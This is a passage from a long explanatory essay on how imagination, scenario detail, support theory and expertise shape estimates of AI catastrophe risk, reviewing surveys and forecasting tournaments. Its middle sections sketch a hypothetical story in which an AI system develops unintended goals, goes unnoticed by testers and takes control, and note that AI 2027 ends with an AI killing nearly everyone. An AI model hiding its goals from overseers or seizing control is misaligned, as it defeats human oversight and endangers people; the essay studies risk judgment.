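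The illness experiment is the most useful of these for AI because it predicts errors in both directions. A researcher who can easily picture an AI system copying itself onto stolen servers may overestimate the risk. Another who tries and fails to imagine how software could kill everyone may conclude that it cannot happen. That difficulty is some evidence against the scenario, since impossible things are hard to construct, but it also depends on the researcher's time and technical knowledge. Both errors can occur without fear. Most students did not find the prospect of a Carter victory frightening, yet imagining it still changed their expectations.

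Psychologists disagree about how much of this comes from ease itself. In a standard experiment, people list either a few or many examples of something and then make a judgment. In one, people who had to recall twelve occasions when they were assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, apparently because twelve were hard to find. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 such studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could reduce it by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also contribute. For example, people who search for many examples may also think of more counterexamples.

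Another explanation does not depend on how easy the outcome is to imagine. In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler argues that people who imagine an outcome temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for less evidence against it and neglect the alternatives. Koehler concludes that any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) summarise research in which merely naming a future event made people judge it likelier. If so, simply asking researchers about human extinction in a survey may raise their estimates.

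Imagining can also correct a judgment. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study, "Pairing Facts with Imagined Consequences Improves Pandemic-Related Risk Perception", which paired an imagined scene with facts about the risk. Carroll's students, by contrast, imagined an election result and learned nothing new about the election. Nobody could run the same exercise for AI extinction, because there is no agreed figure for the risk to pair with the scene.

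### Making a distant risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write vivid stories about their own lives. The system asks people about their circumstances, writes the start of a story in which some event disrupts their life, and suggests phrases as they continue it. The researchers tested it in two preregistered experiments on American topics. In the first, with 1,007 participants, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second, with 894 participants, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted services such as card payments.

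The researchers compared each story-writing group with one that read a professionally written story on a related topic and another that used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and their attitudes to it, such as whether the government should spend more. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 would put the average story-writer above about 69% of the comparison group.

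| Topic | Comparison group | Difference in closeness | Difference in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote on an unrelated topic | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Read a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Wrote on an unrelated topic | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Writing the stories made both risks feel closer, by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the science-funding experiment, the attitudes of people who already knew the topic hardly changed. The researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, though, and the two experiments used different attitude questions.

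The experiments did not measure probability, so people may have wanted more money spent on preventing a satellite attack without thinking one was any likelier. The questions about closeness included whether people could imagine being affected, and people who have just spent several minutes doing so will naturally say yes. Some participants found their stories hard to believe, and one called the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The researchers measured everything straight after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects last. The experiments show that AI can make an unfamiliar danger feel personal within minutes. Other researchers have tested stories about AI catastrophe on audiences.

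### When a longer story seems likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. A man who has had a heart attack and is over 55 has, by definition, had a heart attack. So the probability of both facts cannot be higher than the probability of the heart attack alone. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The conjunction fallacy is judging A and B together to be more probable than B alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 115 undergraduates about Mr. F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the combination. The error rate was 29% when the person over 55 was an unrelated man. Being over 55 helps to explain a heart attack, and people seem to judge an event more probable when it comes with a good explanation.

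Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another group of students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman by likelihood. For half the students, the options included that he had killed one of his employees, and 23% of them ranked this above the option that he was a drug addict. For the other half, the killing option was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above addiction. The second version must be less likely because it excludes killings for any other reason.

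Professional forecasters also judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Poland was under martial law, so an invasion was easy to picture. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating. Students showed a smaller effect, giving an average probability of 2.2% to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America and 3.1% to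 such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. A suspension of relations would have been quite likely after an invasion of Poland. Forecasters may have started from that high probability and not lowered it enough for how unlikely the invasion was.

The forecasters could be defended on the grounds that each saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to the suspension that the others had not considered, which would make their higher estimates sensible. The mistake would then lie with the group that saw only the suspension and overlooked Poland, and the Istanbul result would be more a failure of imagination than of logic. Either way, one sentence about Poland more than tripled the average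 estimate, even though the forecasters already knew about the crisis there.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, which Collins discusses in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argues that many errors of this kind can disappear when people think in frequencies. People who imagine 100 men from the health survey can see that the men over 55 with heart attacks are only some of the men with heart attacks. Thinking in frequencies helps with a survey, but not with one-off events such as a Soviet invasion of Poland or an AI catastrophe.

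### Six likely steps

Stories about AI catastrophe usually have several steps. Suppose that a company builds a system that does AI research better than its staff, and uses it to build a far more capable successor. The successor develops goals that its makers did not intend, and testers fail to notice. Because a competitor is close behind, the company gives the successor wide access to its customers' systems. The successor then takes control, and nobody can take it back. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is

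0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The competitor makes the company's haste easier to believe, just as the motive made the businessman's crime easier to believe. But without the competitor the story would have only five steps and a probability of 33%, because it would also cover cases where the company gave the system wide access for some other reason. A reader who judges the story by its least likely step will put its probability near 80%, because no step is less likely than that.

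AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a much longer story of this kind. It describes AI development at a fictional American company month by month. In one of its two endings, the company's AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of the AI.

The probabilities behind AI 2027 were more modest than its detail might suggest. A note added later explains that, when the scenario was published, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and no other year more than 10%, there is still an 85% chance that human-level AI will not arrive in 2027. Alexander wrote when the scenario came out that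 readers might think of it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw roughly a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. His estimate covers only the speed of progress, not the specific events in the scenario.

The chance that every event in AI 2027 happens as described is practically zero, as it would be for any story with hundreds of details. This isn't a criticism of AI 2027, which was meant to show what a fast transition might look like in practice. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, and objected mainly to using them as the chief method of estimating probabilities. One precaution is to have some people write the scenarios and others estimate the probabilities.

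### Many unlikely routes

The low probability of a detailed story says little about the probability of its ending, which might come about in other ways. Suppose there are five ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe: a single system seizes power, a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, automated weapons start a nuclear war, criminals steal a powerful model and remove its safeguards, or governments and companies gradually hand over so many decisions that people can't regain control. If each has a 3% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

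1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14.

Someone who considers only the first route, and estimates its probability correctly, will say 3%, which is less than a quarter of the total. The total depends on how the routes are related. It would be 15% if no two of them could happen together, and 3% if they always happened together.

Kahneman and Tversky also predicted that people who judge by scenarios would overestimate the probability of events with one plausible route and underestimate that of events with many unlikely ones. They saw this as a reason why plans so often fail. Each part of a building project may be very likely to go well, and the planner can easily picture the project finishing on time. But bad weather, a strike, a bankrupt supplier or many other problems could delay it, and planners rarely add up these risks.

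Imagination can therefore make an AI estimate too high or too low, depending on the person. A researcher who has read a gripping story may overrate the route it describes and forget the other four, and these two errors could cancel out. If the researcher puts the familiar route at 14% and ignores the rest, the overall estimate will be right by accident.

### Support theory

In 1994, Tversky and Koehler proposed support theory, which explains why judged probabilities depend on which possibilities a description mentions. They suggested that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare a description A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

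P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Spelling out the possibilities that a description covers, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually increases its support. It reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to those they had overlooked.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Well over 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so judging specific causes separately made the total for natural causes more accurate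 and the total for unnatural causes less accurate.

To apply the theory to AI, suppose that for some researcher catastrophe has a support of 1 and everything else has a support of 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is then 1/10, or 10%. If a colleague lists five routes to catastrophe and its support doubles, the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the colleague instead lists ways things could go well, such as slower progress, better safety methods or strict regulation, and the support for everything else doubles, the estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%. The researcher may already have known about all of these possibilities.

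Unpacking an event into examples can lower its judged probability if the examples are unusual. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people judged death from disease less likely when the description mentioned uncommon causes than when it only said "disease". This resembles the result with hard-to-imagine symptoms. A list of far-fetched AI disasters might therefore lower a reader's estimate, even though counting more routes to disaster can't lower the true probability.

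Vivid examples also affect how people use very small probabilities. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors in a murder case took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. A juror may ignore a match rate of one in 100,000 but can picture other suspects when told that ten people in a city of a million would match.

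### Can multiplying steps make an estimate too low?

People who estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps can get a figure that is far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance of passing each stage comes to about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the next year, though one surprising result cannot prove that 2% was wrong.

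Forecasters may not treat each step in a scenario as conditional on the earlier ones. A candidate who passes the first three stages of a selection process has shown strengths that make the fourth easier, so the chance of passing it should be higher than it looked at the start. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six steps, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 99% chance of each step, or safer, with a 61% chance of each. Each step then has an average chance of 80%, but the probability of all six is (0.99⁶ + 0.61⁶) / 2, or about 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world they live in and multiplies the averages will get 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

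The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. A writer could split each of the six steps in two without changing the story. To keep the total at 26%, each of the twelve steps would then need a probability of about 89%. Someone who cautiously keeps every step at 80% will arrive at 7%. People are often reluctant to assign 97% to any future event, and this reluctance lowers the total with every step they add.

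A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six claims and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier ones were true. The product is about 5%. Each claim was broad enough to cover many detailed stories, but they still left out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking systems, such as a pathogen that a terrorist designs with AI. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

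Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still the right way to work out the probability of a particular story, as long as each figure takes account of the earlier steps. It also lets other people see which step they disagree about, which a single overall figure does not. But the result covers only that story, so a forecaster who wants the probability of the ending has to add the chances of reaching it in other ways.

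## Are experts less swayed by feeling than other people?

Most participants in the experiments on feeling and imagination were students or members of the public, and few knew much about the risks they were judging. Experts have facts, methods and years of practice, so they may have less need to rely on feeling. Toxicologists are a good group to look at first because their job is to judge how dangerous substances are. Starting in 1988, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed toxicologists in the United States, Canada and Britain with similar questionnaires.

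### Toxicologists and chemicals

Toxicologists learn that any substance can do harm in a large enough amount, and that a dangerous one may do almost none in a tiny amount. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shortened version of a 1992 article, compared 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Many of the residents ignored dose and treated chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the residents recognised that a person exposed to a carcinogen is unlikely to get cancer as a result.

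In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found the same contrast in Canada, where 94% of 150 toxicologists rejected the idea that chemicals are either safe or dangerous with nothing in between. Members of the public were more likely than toxicologists to call a hazard "high risk" for 36 of the 38 hazards. Expertise seems to replace a quick good-or-bad reaction with a more careful judgment.

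But the toxicologists also disagreed with one another, and their answers varied by employer. The table gives the share who agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, scientists can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

| Country | Work in industry | Work in universities | Work in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
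| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The British figures come from *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, for which Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) surveyed 312 members of the British Toxicology Society by post. They also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and 52% of industry toxicologists said it does, compared with 37% of academics. The industry toxicologists' greater trust in animal tests did not extend to tests that found cancer.

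Agreement also fell among the government toxicologists, who had nothing to sell, from 50% for the general statement to 35% for the one about cancer. Loyalty to an employer, or fondness for its products, is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Toxicologists also have a technical reason to discount a positive result. Laboratories often give animals very high doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that some cancers appear only at such doses, which would mean that the tests overstate the danger to people.

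The gap extended beyond industry's own products. Academics were more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, workplace chemicals, suntanning and alcohol, each by more than 15 percentage points. A chemical company has little stake in suntanning. Part of the gap probably reflects who takes which job. Women made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry toxicologists, and women were more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in 27 of the 29 hazards. Slovic and colleagues say that only further research could separate these causes.

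The toxicologists also read the same summary of four animal experiments on an unnamed chemical and judged how strongly each experiment showed that it causes cancer. Only eight of the 312 agreed with an official American panel on all four. Toxicologists who rated everyday hazards as riskier were slightly less willing to accept a trace of the chemical in indoor air. The correlation was −0.13 in Britain and −0.24 in Canada, so a toxicologist's general outlook on risk accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in this judgment.

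*The affect heuristic*, by Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, describes a later British study that tested the link with feeling directly. Toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good, then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than one hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At that level the risk from every chemical should be close to zero, so feelings should hardly matter. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists gave higher risk ratings to the chemicals they felt worse about, and the median correlation between feeling and risk was −0.50.

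That is strong evidence that experts' feelings and risk judgments go together, but weaker evidence that the feelings distort the judgments. Only about a third of the toxicologists in the postal survey agreed that gene-damaging carcinogens have a threshold dose below which they cause no cancer. Someone who believes that no dose of such a chemical is entirely safe has a reason to worry more about a trace of benzene than a trace of aspirin, and may call benzene "bad" for the same reason. Still, regulators account for each chemical's potency when they set exposure levels, so exposures a hundred times below those levels should differ little in risk.

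In the postal survey, 91% of the toxicologists agreed that "when emotions influence scientific judgments, rationality suffers".

### Are experts' judgments different, or better?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risk. They found little empirical evidence that the two groups judge risk differently, or that experts are more accurate. The early studies had weak methods. The later ones compared groups that differed in more than expertise, including in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk ratings.

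The Canadian survey is a good example of the problem, because 77% of the toxicologists who replied were men, and men in the general public also tend to rate hazards as less risky than women do. In Portland, laypeople with more education were also less worried about chemicals. A group of highly educated men with no training in toxicology might therefore have given ratings somewhere between those of the public and the toxicologists. But being male is unlikely to make someone know more about dose, so Rowe and Wright's objection applies more to how risky people say things are than to what they know.

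Whether experts are more accurate is a separate question, and researchers can test it only where there are records of outcomes. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) compared students with insurance underwriters, who price the risk of death for a living. Both groups had trouble putting numbers on the risks but were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. The researchers question whether experts are better than lay people at judging the size of a risk.

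If underwriters have no clear advantage over students, even with mortality tables to work from, AI researchers' estimates for an event that has never happened don't deserve automatic trust. But a student who has read about car crashes and cancer all their life already knows much of what an underwriter knows about their relative frequency. Few laypeople have comparable knowledge of how AI systems work.

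### How AI researchers weigh risk against benefit

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of them on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

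| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts expected more from AI, saw less risk in it and thought it more useful, although on average even they rated the scenarios slightly negatively. To see how people combined risk and benefit into an overall verdict, Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation to each group's ratings:

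experts: value ≈ −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value ≈ −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Here the ratings run from −1 to +1. If a scenario's risk rating rises by 10 points on the larger scale and its benefit rating stays the same, its predicted value falls by about 2 points for experts and 3.6 points for the public. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts and about twice as much for the public.

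Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts' familiarity with AI may reduce the weight they give to risk. Consistent with this explanation, the inverse correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was much weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). People who know a technology well may be able to see it as both useful and dangerous.

The same numbers would appear if AI researchers liked AI. People rarely spend years on a technology they dislike, and someone who feels good about it will be more impressed by its benefits than troubled by its risks. Experts who saw more benefit in the scenarios also thought them more likely to come true, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.14 for the public. Either wishful thinking or the reasonable belief that companies build useful things first would produce that pattern.

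Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. The experts were 78% men with a median age of about 37, while the public sample was 48% men with a median age of 51. Both groups also worked fast. The median expert finished in nine and a half minutes, or less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, which is too little time for experts to use their expertise fully. Brauner and colleagues accept that the method captures affective reactions more than careful thought.

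Experts and the public had one of their widest gaps over the scenario in which AI destroys humanity. On the likelihood scale, where −100 means that it will not happen, experts averaged −76 and the public −20. But another of the public's answers casts doubt on their average, because they rated the destruction of humanity as less bad overall (−43) than an AI that knows everything about them (−47). Some people must have clicked near the middle of the scale without much thought, which would push the average likelihood up towards zero whatever they believed.

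### Does knowing the arguments make researchers more worried?

An AI researcher can be excellent at training image classifiers and know nothing about the arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This safety term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

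Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

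A correlation of −0.23 means that knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The correlation also doesn't show whether knowing the term changes opinion, because people who are worried about AI look for books and papers on it and pick up the vocabulary there. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge. These researchers knew the terms and worried the most, but they were somewhat less familiar with the machine-learning terms. A sceptic could therefore argue that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work, and the survey data can't rule that out either.

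Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence on cause. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: an argument about the dangers of AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. Only 87 people reached the final part, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study. But if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a leading expert should have made a noticeable difference.

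With a response rate of about 10%, the survey probably drew people with an interest in the subject, as Field acknowledges.

### What a broader panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Experts answered it for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

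| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger could therefore be disagreement about speed. By these figures, an expert who is calm about AI because they expect slow progress would not stay calm if they came to expect rapid progress.

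The experts expected rapid progress to bring large benefits as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which describes the following wave, reports that their forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy. If the panel had judged the rapid scenario by a single good or bad feeling, their estimates of risk should have fallen as their estimates of benefit rose. This is only a mild point in the experts' favour, because the scenario describes a powerful technology, and anyone can see that such a technology could do more good and more harm.

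The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public therefore saw less risk than the experts did, the reverse of what Slovic's team found for chemicals. One likely reason is that the threshold is low. A single airliner crash can kill well over 50 people, and a forecaster who considers how many power grids, weapons and vehicles AI will run over 25 years will find many ways to reach that number. Members of the public may read "major harm" and picture something out of the ordinary.

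In these figures, experts see less risk than the public in a broad range of AI applications but more risk of a deadly accident or attack, so they are not uniformly calmer or more alarmed.

### Who chooses which field

Estimates from people who work on AI safety are much higher than the panel's. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The answers of the 59 who agreed to share them ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

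The attendees' question differed from the panel's because it included permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. However, the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about a similar outcome, and its median was 5%. That leaves a fivefold difference, and who was invited must explain much of it.

Suppose 1,000 graduate students in machine learning have read the same papers. After thinking it over, 900 of them put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. Half of the worried students go into AI safety, and so do ten of the others. The median estimate is then 30% among those in AI safety and 2% among everyone else, even though nobody has changed their mind, become more emotional or become better informed since choosing a field.

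Ordinary AI researchers are also self-selected. Someone who finds the technology exciting is more likely to spend a career building it, and someone who thinks it will end badly may leave. In Field's survey, average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.6 among industry professionals and 1.6 among safety researchers. Because the people in each group chose that work, neither group's median shows what an impartial person would believe after learning what they know.

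Recruitment also affects who answers a survey. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were recruited mainly through one organisation's newsletter and its posts on X. They were mostly junior, expected powerful AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe.

Agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who disagreed were less likely to join. But this selection does not make the shared belief wrong. People who think house fires are a serious danger are probably more likely to become fire inspectors, and they then learn more about fires than most people. A reader who wants to discount the inspectors' opinions needs some evidence that their original worry was mistaken.

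Definitions can create gaps as large as any of these. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The panel's median for 2030, by contrast, was 1% even with rapid progress. But the 24 types include discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, which are not expected to kill a tenth of humanity, so the two groups were using "catastrophic" to mean different things.

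### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they did not choose to spend their careers on AI or any other danger. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 of them debated with 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first gave their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their answers at each stage, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 and 2030.

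Experts and superforecasters remained far apart after months of argument. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a wider gap in a follow-up with forecasters chosen for their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

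The groups also disagreed about pandemics. Clancy lists their median estimates of the probability that a pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. For an engineered pathogen, experts said about 10% and superforecasters 4%. For a natural one, experts said about 8% and superforecasters less than 4%. Both groups could consult the long historical record of natural pandemics, so the gap can't be entirely due to superforecasters' ignorance of a new technology. Part of it may come from the experts' social circles. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on existential risk.

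The organisers also noticed that people who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to give high estimates for others. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, apart from their views on AI. Slovic and colleagues had seen something similar among the Canadian toxicologists. When they compared each of the 38 hazards with every other, 96% of the pairs were positively correlated. Toxicologists who saw more risk in nuclear power, for example, also tended to see more in street drugs.

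A gloomy or anxious temperament would produce such correlations. So would some people's habit of seldom giving any probability below 5%. But estimates of different risks can also be correlated for sensible reasons. A person who thinks that governments handle emergencies badly should expect more deaths from pandemics, nuclear crises and AI. A war between major powers could make all three worse, and the concerned forecasters in the follow-up said that such a war would considerably change their estimate of AI risk.

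In 2025 the organisers scored the tournament questions whose answers were known. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. This happened in July 2025. People who had been more accurate on the scored questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

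The accuracy results are no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100, but they point to a weakness in the superforecasters' reasoning. When asked to assume that AI as capable as humans would arrive by 2070, superforecasters had more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. They had thought such progress unlikely, and one participant recalled that many of them took the latest advances for another round of hype. By their own logic, they should have raised their estimates as AI progressed faster than they had forecast. Emotion isn't needed to explain this factual error, although memories of earlier disappointments with AI may have made it easier to dismiss the advances as hype.

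Later forecasts by the two groups have been much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the expert panel, reports few differences between experts and superforecasters, or between professions. In the ninth wave, superforecasters put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI accident slightly higher than the experts did. Four years of visible progress may have settled some of the old disagreement, though the later forecasts involved different people and different questions.

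### Temperament, selection and knowledge

The toxicologists' ratings give a rough idea of how much temperament could matter. The average correlation between their ratings of any two hazards was 0.24, so a toxicologist's rating of one hazard accounts for about 6% of the variation in their rating of another. Even if all of that came from a cheerful or anxious disposition, most of the disagreement about a particular hazard would remain unexplained. Temperament may matter more in estimates of AI extinction, because the evidence is thinner.

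Disagreements that come from differences in knowledge should shrink when people share what they know. Disagreement among experts seems to have shrunk about the pace of AI progress, which anyone can now check, but hardly at all about the long-run danger. It is therefore unlikely that they still disagree about the danger only because the sceptics hadn't heard the arguments or the worried hadn't heard a good reply. Both sides may still have relevant knowledge that is hard to share, such as an engineer's sense of how often systems fail in practice.

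Selection explains why groups differ, but not why any individual holds their view. To measure selection, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they specialise and again some years later. If future safety researchers already gave high estimates as students, they were worried before they entered the field. If the estimates were similar at first and diverged later, the work itself would have caused the difference, either because the students learned something or because they came to share their colleagues' feelings.

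The toxicologists' ratings of tiny exposures suggest a way to test for the influence of feeling specifically. AI researchers could quickly rate several AI systems from bad to good, then estimate how often each one had deceived its testers in a published experiment that the researchers had not read. If those who liked a system guessed too low and those who disliked it guessed too high, that would show that feeling influences expert judgment about AI. Nobody could call the feeling foresight, because the true rates would already be on record.

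## Do films, stories and warnings change estimates of AI risk?

AI researchers' feelings about AI come partly from outside their work. Most of them have probably seen films about dangerous machines, such as *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system tries to wipe out humanity. They also read articles, hear talks and argue with friends. Any of these could change a researcher's estimate of AI risk by supplying a fact, making a scenario easier to picture, or frightening the researcher.

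Researchers have used three methods to test whether films, stories and warnings change estimates of AI risk. Some ask people what they watch and what they believe about AI, and check whether the answers are correlated. A correlation can't show cause, since people who already worry about AI may choose films about it. Others randomly choose who sees a message and compare the groups afterwards, which can show cause. A third group questions the same people before and after a film, article or talk. Without a comparison group, these researchers can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of guessing what the organisers want to hear.

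Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public, and many of the studies measured concern or support for a policy rather than probability estimates. AI researchers know far more about the subject and may react differently.

### What film viewers believe

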